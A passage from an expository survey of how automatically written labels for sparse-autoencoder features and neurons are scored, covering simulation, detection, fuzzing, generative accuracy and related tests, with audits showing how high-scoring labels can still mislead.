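Detection and fuzzing treat the label "spiders" differently on the passage "A hairy spider's web", where the feature activates on both "spider" and "web". In detection, the scorer would correctly say that the passage activates the feature, so the label wouldn't be penalized for leaving out webs. In fuzzing, both words would be marked, and a careful scorer would wrongly reject the marking because "web" doesn't fit the label, which would lower the label's score. Detection would reveal the omission only on passages that mention webs but not spiders.

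Neuronpedia gives the formula for its version of the fuzzing score as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of passages on which the feature is active, $TP$ is how many of them the scorer gets right, and $N$ and $TN$ are the same for the passages on which it is inactive. This average, known as balanced accuracy, penalizes labels that fit everything. If the label were "any text at all", the scorer would always answer 1 and end up with 0.5, the same as guessing. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, labels assigned to the wrong features had a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Labels for an SAE left at its random starting values reached about 0.55, while correctly assigned labels for a trained SAE reached about 0.75.

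Since each answer is only a 1 or a 0, researchers can test many more passages. Neuronpedia uses 100 on which the feature is inactive and 100 on which it is active, ten from each tenth of the range from weak to strong activations. Including weak activations can change a label's score considerably. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations suggested "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. A label written from those examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A second label, written from examples across the whole range, added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the test had used only the strongest activations, the first label would probably have done about as well as the second.

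**Surprisal** scoring requires no answers from the scorer. It measures how much easier a text $x$ becomes to predict once a language model has read the label $z$:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

Here $\tilde z$ is a stand-in label, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should help more on texts that activate the feature than on other texts. The score is the probability that the label helps more on a randomly chosen activating text than on a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

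**Embedding** scoring works like a search engine. A small model turns the label and each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measure how similar the lists are. They then calculate the score as for surprisal, using similarity in place of the gain. The small model has 400 million parameters, and using one with 7 billion didn't improve the scores much.

### Cost and agreement

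Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, and compared different methods' scores for 800 labels of Gemma 2 9B features. People also rated how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, on a four-point scale. The correlations below compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the labels in the same order.

| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
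|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The costs for simulation, fuzzing and detection assume that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, is the scorer. Simulation has two prices because it can be run in two ways. The cheaper way gets all the predictions in one pass, but it requires probabilities that the companies behind the best closed models don't provide. Predicting one token at a time avoids this requirement but costs five times as much, and would cost $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer.

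Fuzzing resembles simulation most closely because both depend on identifying the right tokens. It also matched the human ratings best, at less than a fifth of the price of the cheaper simulation. Embedding and surprisal scores agreed well with each other (0.79) but poorly with simulation and human ratings. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the embedding score as a quick first pass to separate features with bad labels from those with good ones.

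The reason scores disagree is often informative. One label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. The scorer could confirm that a marked "is" fitted the label, but so many English passages contain such a verb that the label did little to help it find the ones that activated the feature.

A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, whereas for simulation it had to predict which parts of an address would activate the feature. Another feature was active on the word "plus", and its long label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. The sentences that activated this feature shared only that word, so embedding, which measures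 overall meaning, didn't help.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible. They also note that none of the scores accounts for a label's length, although they think shorter labels are generally more useful.

### Scoring a label by the feature's effects

All of these scores test a label against what activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6. A label such as "promotes words about reputation" might be exactly right but help a scorer very little, because the scorer would have to work out from each passage whether the model was about to use such a word.

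**Intervention** scoring tests effects directly. The researchers have the model continue some prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. They then measure how much more likely the label seems to a scorer that has read the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the label, $x$ a prompt, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ a normal one. If strengthening the feature makes the model write about reputation, a label about reputation should then seem more likely. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be easy to label but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change next-token probabilities by the same amount on average.

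Features from a trained SAE scored higher on this test than features from a random SAE, and correct labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. A feature's intervention score had a slight negative correlation with its fuzzing score. The intervention score used a label written from the feature's effects, while the fuzzing score used one written from its activating texts. This suggests that some features with poor labels would be easier to describe by their effects.

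Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to write such labels. VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens a feature most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, calculated as on a Neuronpedia page. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, fixes the feature at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most on average. Neither method searches a large collection of text for activating examples, so both need much less compute than the usual approach. But they depend on the model's vocabulary, and may fail on features that words don't express well, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

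Their tests of the input and output sides are now usually called the **input score** and the **output score**. The input test takes the highest activation in each sentence and compares the averages for sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature. The threshold is low, because any difference in the right direction passes. If a feature reaches 80 on its strongest texts, a label would still pass with an average of 0.5 on sentences that should activate it and 0.4 on sentences that shouldn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail test may oversimplify, but it let them compare methods across thousands of features.

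In the output test, each of the three sets of steered text contains twelve short continuations of open-ended prompts such as "I think", generated at four steering strengths. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy.

For one group of Gemma 2 features, labels written from activating texts passed the input test about 57% of the time. This rose to 67% when the explainer also received the tokens from VocabProj, so evidence about a feature's effects can improve a description of its inputs. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, choosing the best of several candidate labels by simulation score raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but labels written from the promoted tokens still did better on the output test. Selecting labels by simulation score therefore favors good descriptions of inputs only.

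### Generative accuracy

A language model should also be able to use a label to write new texts that activate the feature. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version of this test from 2023, called SASC (Summarize and Score). It measures how many standard deviations higher the activation is on texts written to fit the label than on unrelated text. EleutherAI ran a similar test on 300 labels in 2024, with ten new texts for each, and found that for many labels, none of the texts activated the feature.

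Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, call their version **generative accuracy**. In the form that *SAEExplainer* adopts from them, a language model writes $N = 10$ sentences from the label alone, and the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\Big[\max_{t\in s_k} f(t) > T\Big]$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ of sentence $s_k$, $T$ is half of the highest activation that Neuronpedia has recorded for the feature, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Seven successful sentences out of ten would give 0.7. A label that narrowly passes the input test with a mean activation of 0.5 out of 80 would get nothing here.

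Han and colleagues used this test alongside predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activations on existing texts. They applied both to labels that GPT-5 wrote with Neuronpedia's method, for features from four layers in each of three models. Predictive accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, and generative accuracy from 0.09 to 0.75. The individual figures are uncertain because each layer had only ten features, but generative accuracy was lower in eleven of the twelve layers, usually by a wide margin. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, for example, predictive accuracy was 0.65 and generative accuracy was 0.09.

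One of the Qwen features shows how this can happen. The label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" sounds reasonable for a feature that is active on "can't", but the activation was zero when Han and colleagues tested "won't" and "don't". A scorer given only the label might do well on existing texts if few of the texts where the feature is inactive contain a contraction. But a model asked to write negative contractions will produce "won't" and "don't", and the label will fail.

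Generative accuracy is worse at catching labels that are too narrow. EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would be active on every sentence written from the label "'stop' after 'don't'". The label would get a perfect score even though it leaves out "won't". Detection can catch this error because its passages are chosen using the feature's activations rather than written from the label.

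### Scores in use in 2026

Simulation scoring is still common. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the 2023 method as the dominant framework for automated interpretability. Researchers also use smaller versions of it to check features that matter to their own projects. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had GPT-5 predict the activation of one feature on 24 new cases and reported a correlation of 0.67. That is a good result for one feature, but 24 cases is a small sample.

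Neuronpedia offers EleutherAI's fuzzing score for labels, and *SAEExplainer* reports generative accuracy together with the input and output scores. No score has replaced the others, so readers need to know which one a paper uses before they compare its numbers with another paper's. For example, a generative accuracy of 0.5 means that half of the sentences strongly activated the feature, while a fuzzing score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

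Many published labels have no score. Neuronpedia lists four labels for feature 387 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "numerical values related to sport scores or statistics", and users contributed the other three, including "Number that is smaller than the previous one" and "Phrases saying what something is". These labels predict quite different activations, and Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" under each.

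A label could do well on every test and still describe something the model never learned in training, or be no better than a different label, because none of the scores tests for either problem. The table shows what each score can establish about a label.

| Score | Claim it can test | Claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label predicts the pattern of activation, token by token, on a few texts | The label excludes similar texts on which the feature is inactive |
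| Ablation | The predicted activations are close enough to leave the model's output nearly unchanged | The label describes what the neuron does to the output |
| Detection | The label separates passages that activate the feature from random ones | The label identifies the right tokens within a passage |
| Fuzzing | The label fits the tokens on which the feature is active | The label is specific enough to find those tokens without marks |
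| Surprisal | The label makes activating texts easier to predict than other texts | The label identifies the right tokens |
| Embedding | The label is close in meaning to the activating texts | The label captures a pattern in single words or grammar |
| Intervention | Strengthening the feature makes the model write text that fits the label | The label describes what activates the feature |
| Input score | Texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than other texts do | The activation is strong, or the label covers everything that activates the feature |
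| Output score | The label matches what the model writes under steering with the feature | The feature has the same effect at its ordinary strength |
| Generative accuracy | Texts written to fit the label activate the feature strongly | The label covers everything that activates the feature |

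## How labels that score well turn out to be wrong

Detection and fuzzing tests use about as many active examples as inactive ones. But an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere in ordinary text, so a label can score very well on these tests and still mislead anyone who applies it to such text.

### A 95% score for a rare feature

Suppose that a feature is active on one token in 1,000. Using the feature's label, a scorer recognizes 95% of the tokens on which the feature is active, but also wrongly accepts 5% of the tokens on which it is inactive. On a balanced test, it would score 95%. In a million tokens of ordinary text, its predictions would come out like this:

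| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts "active" | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Scorer predicts "inactive" | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 tokens that the scorer picks out, or 1.9%, activate the feature. If $\pi$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, $r$ the share of those that the scorer recognizes, and $f$ the share of inactive tokens that it wrongly accepts, then

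$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the chosen tokens to be real activations, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. A test with 100 inactive examples can't measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer gets all 100 right, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would make precision only about 3%. Many features are also rarer than the one in this example. Paulo and colleagues say that less than 0.01% of the relevant texts activate each SAE feature. If the feature in the example were active on one token in 10,000 and $f$ were still 5%, precision would drop to 0.2%.

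Some of these false alarms may come from the scorer misapplying a correct label, so the calculation doesn't prove that the label is wrong. But a score of 95% is no evidence that the label would pick out the right tokens in ordinary text.

### Random texts make broad labels look good

If a label is too broad, the scorer will mostly go wrong on texts that resemble the activating ones, and a random sample contains few of these. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label describes leaves the neuron inactive. If a share $p$ of all texts contain "2001", the chance that five random texts include at least one of them is

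$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With "2001" in one text in 1,000, that chance is 0.5%. Using a hundred random texts would raise it to nearly 10%, but a sample that contained any such text would usually contain just one, and a mistake on it would lower balanced accuracy by half a percentage point.

*SAEExplainer* describes a real feature that responds to text about Dart, a programming language. Its label on Neuronpedia was about web development instructions, and none of the texts written from that label activated the feature. But if the inactive passages in a test were about football and tax law, the label would probably be enough to pick out the passages about Dart.

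*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) proposes testing labels on close negatives, which are sentences chosen because they resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the Dart feature, a JavaScript tutorial might be a close negative. In the example of the years, if half of the inactive texts contained "2001", the scorer would wrongly accept that half, and balanced accuracy would fall from almost 1 to 0.75.

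Ma and colleagues' close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad. They therefore changed how labels are written as well as how they are tested. Their labels have separate components, so the explainer doesn't have to cover several unrelated meanings with one vague phrase. The explainer also revises each label repeatedly, searching a tree of possible revisions. Both changes improved the labels.

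Another way to find close negatives is to use the SAE's other features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 random texts that don't activate its feature, and separately on up to 50 that don't activate it but do activate a feature with a similar direction. Separating the two results makes sense because close negatives are deliberately unrepresentative, so a label that fails on many of them may fail on very little ordinary text.

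Active and inactive examples can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested a rule that ignores the label and only counts the marked tokens in each passage. On stored scoring data for 500 randomly chosen features, the rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of tokens marked in inactive passages, and 0.905 when that number had to be inferred from the marks. Language models that were given the labels scored 0.838 on the same data. The models may not have used this shortcut, and the paper does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence of a label's quality when a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

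### An audit of the best-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had high simulation scores (at least 0.8) and ran two checks on each.

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on them.
2. The researchers searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each string fitted the label.

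They went through the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label (recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons got an F1 score of zero, so the real labels did contain information, but they were often badly wrong. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but inactive on "Thursday".

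Among the 300 labels, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. But all of the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and even a good measure might not predict much over such a narrow range. The low recall is also partly excusable, because OpenAI took a high score to mean that a label accounts for the neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. The low precision is harder to excuse, since more than a third of the examples that fitted a label did not activate the neuron at all.

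Many labels are vague, which is part of the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. The score depends on which reading the scorer chooses.

They also tested whether neurons with a given kind of label had the expected effects. They wrote tasks that depended on common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well the matching labels had scored. They then swapped the top neurons' activations between prompts, as in their test with years, and counted how often the answer changed as expected, using anywhere from the top 1% of neurons to all of them.

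On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but in every case neurons chosen by label had much less effect than neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens.

The labels don't deserve all the blame for this. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so individual neurons may be the wrong things to label. The neurons chosen by their activations also had an advantage, because the researchers selected them using the test prompts. Even so, the comparison suggests that some neurons were much more useful than others and that the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

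### Newer labels

This audit covered only GPT-4's neuron labels from 2023. Paulo and colleagues later found that labels for SAE features score much better than labels for neurons. The choice of explainer made less difference in their tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little higher than Llama 3.1 70B's, and both were about as good as labels written by a person.

Overly broad labels are still common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to turn the labels of some features into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a computer can match exactly. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with F1 scores above 99.5 out of 100, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and regular expressions work best for labels about particular words, so labels about abstract themes might do worse.

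A feature that seems to represent reasoning, because it is more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, might only respond to words that are common in such solutions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* by inserting tokens into text and by having a language model look for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that sparse autoencoders can favor simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. Steering with the features also made little difference to the model's benchmark results, although that test was small.

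### Judging a label by the strongest activations

Explainers still usually get a feature's strongest activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the ten highest-activating passages as the standard input. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range of activations. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive texts but missed more of the weaker activations. Some labels written from the whole range were too broad to mean much. A researcher who writes and tests a label using only the strongest examples won't notice the weaker activations it misses.

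Sampling the whole range doesn't help if the scorer only outputs yes or no. Suppose a feature is strongly active on "terrified" and weakly active on "uneasy". A label that reverses these strengths still picks out the right texts, so it passes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* created 80 such artificial features, each with a correct label and a reversed one. A scoring rule that compares strengths was better than yes-or-no detection at identifying the correct label, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

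People who rate labels also often see only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall. If a neuron in an image model responds to cats, all of its strongest images will fit the label "animals", and the raters will never see the dogs that leave it inactive.

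*Beyond Top Activations* proposes measuring the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole collection of images. Doing this directly would be expensive, since at $0.004 per rating, having three people check 50,000 images for one label costs $600. The final version (2026) reduces the cost in two ways.

The first technique is to choose the images more carefully. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample might contain no examples. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and takes little compute to run, estimates which images show the concept. The researchers then mostly sample images that should contribute a lot to the correlation, either because the neuron is strongly active on them or because they probably show the concept. To avoid biasing the result, they weight each image by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its chance of selection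 in a random sample and $q(x)$ is its actual chance. An image that was ten times as likely to be selected as in a random sample therefore counts for a tenth as much. This reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

The second is to combine the ratings using Bayes' rule. The raters, who were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose that a concept appears in 5% of images and that two out of three raters say it appears in a particular one. A majority vote would accept this. But one of the two positive ratings cancels out the negative one, which leaves odds of

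$$\frac{0.77}{0.23} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.18$$

or a probability of about 15%. Even if all three raters said yes, the probability would be only 66%. Combining ratings in this way, with either a fixed starting probability or one from SigLIP, reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of a study from about $90,000 to $2,160, which covers three ratings on each of 180 images for 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the estimated correlations are still expected to be off by an average of about 20% of the true value when SigLIP supplies the starting probabilities, and 25% when it doesn't. SigLIP alone was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per label, so paying people is worthwhile only if their ratings are combined with SigLIP's or there are more than about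 800 per label.

The study compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image models. The best, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only 0.21. It chooses labels from a fixed list of concepts but fits them to the whole range of activations. Two methods that use language models to write labels, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, averaged 0.11 and 0.10. The researchers think these two scored low partly because they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific.

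The ranking is less certain than these averages suggest. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, and the ratings used SigLIP for their starting probabilities. When the researchers used a fixed starting probability instead, Linear Explanations' lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was no longer statistically significant, though it still beat both language-model methods. The raters weren't experts, which may have favored simple labels. The researchers expect language models to do better on SAE features, whose strongest activations are a better guide to their other activations.

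### Search and triage

Many people use labels to find some relevant features or texts quickly before looking more closely, so they don't need the labels to be exactly right. An imperfect label can still be a useful filter. In the example of the rare feature, the label is a bad description because it is right about only 2% of the tokens the scorer selects. But the selected tokens make up 5% of the text and contain 95% of the activations, so someone who reads only those tokens will find activations 19 times as often as someone who reads at random.

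Oikarinen and colleagues tested a similar use of labels. For each category in three collections of photographs, they found the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name, then compared its activity on pairs of photographs, one from the category and one from outside it. The neuron was more active on the photograph from the category in 68% to 79% of pairs, depending on the collection and the labelling method, compared with 50% for guessing. Linear Explanations again did best. So labels with an average correlation of around 0.2 were good enough to find useful neurons, but even the best labels got about a fifth of the pairs wrong.

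*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used labelled SAE features to describe how datasets differ, at between a half and an eighth of the cost of using a language model. Many of a feature's errors will cancel out if they are equally common in both datasets, but a wrong label would still misdescribe a real difference. If one dataset contained more Dart code, someone relying on Neuronpedia's label would report that it contained more web development.

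The harm a wrong label does in a search depends on the kind of mistake. If the label is too broad, the search will return mostly relevant texts but miss many others. Someone who used the Dart feature to search for web development might wrongly conclude that a dataset contained hardly any. A search can miss relevant texts even when the label is good, since *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many interpretable features fail to activate on texts very similar to those that activate them.

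If the label covers only some of what activates the feature, a search that uses the feature will return irrelevant texts. These are a nuisance for someone browsing, but similar false matches can make an automatic alarm useless. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, considers shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature is too active. The feature is also active on many things that aren't code errors, so it would cause too many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the alarm would then miss some real errors.

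Searching by label also works only if the label leads to the right feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. Most of the features (82%) shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". These labels could all be accurate, and detection would not penalize them for being shared. McCann suggests a test in which a scorer uses a feature's label to distinguish texts that activate it from texts that activate a similar feature. The scorer can only guess if "plural nouns" fits both features equally well.

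The overlap in this collection is probably unusually high, since many of its features concern singular and plural grammar. The overlap matters little to someone who only wants to find passages with plural nouns, because any of the 101 features might work, but it matters much more to someone who wants to switch off the feature the model uses to choose between "is" and "are".

For most searches, reading a sample of the retrieved texts, including some that activate the feature only weakly, is an easy safeguard. If the texts don't fit the label, a better label may solve the problem, unless the feature has no coherent pattern to describe, a failure *DECODE* calls "noisy activation".

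## Whether the explainer or the feature is at fault

A label can be poor because the explainer missed a pattern or because the feature has no single pattern to describe. A low detection or fuzzing score is compatible with either cause, but the remedies differ. If the explainer missed a pattern, researchers can give it more evidence, a better prompt or a stronger model. If the feature responds to an arbitrary mixture of texts, rewording its label won't help much, and researchers would do better to retrain the SAE or ignore the feature.

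### Four scores for each label

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give each label four scores and use the pattern of high and low scores to work out what went wrong. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes the test sentences and rates the passages.

**Clarity** tests whether the label is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. The model writes sentences from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random passages. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text with the labelled concept and $a_n$ the activation on a text without it, the score is

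$$\big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

If the written sentence has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8. Because clarity is an absolute value, a neuron whose activation is reliably lower on the concept also scores well, which makes sense for neurons that represent something with negative activations.

**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural passages, some with the feature's strongest activations and some with weaker ones. The model rates the concept in each passage as absent, partly present or clearly present, and the researchers discard the partly present passages. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched GPT-4o's for 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated absent and 79% of those it rated clearly present, but only 45% of those it rated partly present.

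**Purity** uses the same ratings to test whether the strongest activations belong only to the labelled concept. The researchers rank the passages by activation. For each passage that contains the concept, they calculate what share of the passages ranked at or above it contain the concept, then average these shares.

Suppose a feature is labeled "spiders", and 10 of 100 rated passages are about spiders. The ten strongest activations are on passages about tax law, the next ten are on the spider passages, and the other 80 passages come last. Each spider passage has a higher activation than 80 of the 90 others, so responsiveness is 0.78. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten tax passages rank first.

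**Faithfulness**, in spite of its name, measures the feature's effect on what the model writes, much like the output score. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any steering strength, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Steering that raised the share from 10% to 55% would score 0.5.

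Puri and colleagues illustrate the patterns with four features:

| Feature | What is wrong | Scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | The label is "belt", but the feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Explainer |
| 1776 | The feature responds strongly to "each", but also to many unrelated words | Lower clarity and purity | Feature |
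| 7657 | The label captures the main concept, but other concepts also activate the feature | Low purity | Feature |
| 10647 | The label is too broad | Low responsiveness and purity | Explainer |

The result in the first row probably occurs because a model asked to write about belts will write about clothing, whereas the natural passages that activate the feature all contain the word "belt".

These patterns are only clues to whether the explainer or the feature is at fault. Purity is low both for the broad label and for the two features with mixed activations. Puri and colleagues also allow a label to list several unrelated concepts, so a longer label could in principle raise the purity of feature 7657.

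A more direct test is to keep the feature and change the label, which Puri and colleagues did with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The existing labels came from an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores, and many had low purity. The top 10% of labels by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues then wrote new labels from the neurons' strongest activations. Clarity fell slightly, but responsiveness and purity rose substantially. The neurons hadn't changed, so the explainer caused at least part of the low purity.

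### Three experts and 16,384 features

DECODE, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves people to judge whether the explainer or the feature is at fault. It covers all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature comes with 20 activating texts, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has an embedding score, plus detection and fuzzing scores from Llama. The system groups similar phrases from the three labels to show where the explainers agree.

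An expert works through three stages:

1. Compare pairs of features with similar directions. If two features divide one concept arbitrarily, the expert marks them as "incoherent splitting", which is the SAE's fault.
2. Compare the remaining features with their labels. If the labels capture the pattern in the activating texts, the feature is "well explained".
3. Find out what went wrong with the rest. In "missed syntax" the explainers overlooked a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, and in "missed context" they overlooked a topic or tone. In "noisy activation" the texts have no coherent pattern, so the SAE is at fault.

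A classifier learns from the expert's judgments and sorts the remaining features. Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each spent about two hours making between 138 and 168 judgments. The table gives the final number of features in each category, with the number sorted by hand in brackets.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
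| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |

In all three sessions, about half of the features (45% to 51%) ended up well explained, and 84% to 90% of the failures were traced to the SAE. If this is right, better explainer prompts would fix only a small part of the problem.

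The percentages are rough, because each expert found at most 25 noisy features by hand and the classifier added more than 7,000. To check the results, one of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The experts' judgments had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 against these labels, averaged over the five categories, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The system was designed to choose ambiguous features for inspection, so the classifier may have done better on ordinary ones. But the experts disagreed mainly about how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones, and the headline figure depends on that boundary.

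Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by their scores alone. This method misclassified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. In their sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87%. Sorting by scores did better on features that really were well explained, recognizing 84% of them compared with the experts' 55% to 75%. The cut-off was lenient, since a feature passed if its average score was above 0.35 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A higher cut-off would presumably have passed fewer noisy features but rejected more well-explained ones.

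When the explainer and the scorer are both language models, they could also agree on a false label that people might catch by reading the activating texts.

Even a person cannot see some faults by reading one feature at a time. Feature 13143 is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 is active only on "state". Each label was faithful to the evidence for its feature, but the first expert compared the two features and found that 13143 covered every word with the prefix except "state". There is no conceptual reason for this exception, and anyone who used feature 13143 to find words starting with "sta" would miss one of the most common.

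### What the experts could overlook

A feature may look noisy because the reader hasn't found its pattern. The second expert usually read the explainers' consensus before the activating texts. For feature 10361 the consensus was "missing". The expert found few matches for this idea in the texts and rejected the labels. In the third stage, the expert looked more closely, found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". The same thing happened with two other features.

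Kim and colleagues attribute these reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first idea one meets. The other two experts formed their own hypotheses first and didn't have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence before the consensus. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence for a general rule, but the recommendation takes little effort to follow. Anchoring made this expert too harsh on the explainers, apparently by encouraging a literal search for "missing".

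The experts also worked mainly from activating texts, so a feature could look noisy to them even if it had a clear effect on the output, as the one that promotes words about reputation does. Kim and colleagues accept that such features, and those with several distinct meanings, may belong in a separate category from noisy activation. Some of the faults that DECODE attributes to the SAE may therefore come from the choice of evidence.

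The usual measures of an SAE's quality also can't show whether the explainer or the feature is at fault. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to SAEs for image models by captioning small patches of each picture, and they validated the scores in a user study. Standard measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations and how few features it uses, did not correlate with these scores or with one another, so an SAE could do well on them and still have features that nobody can interpret.

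### Agents that test their own labels

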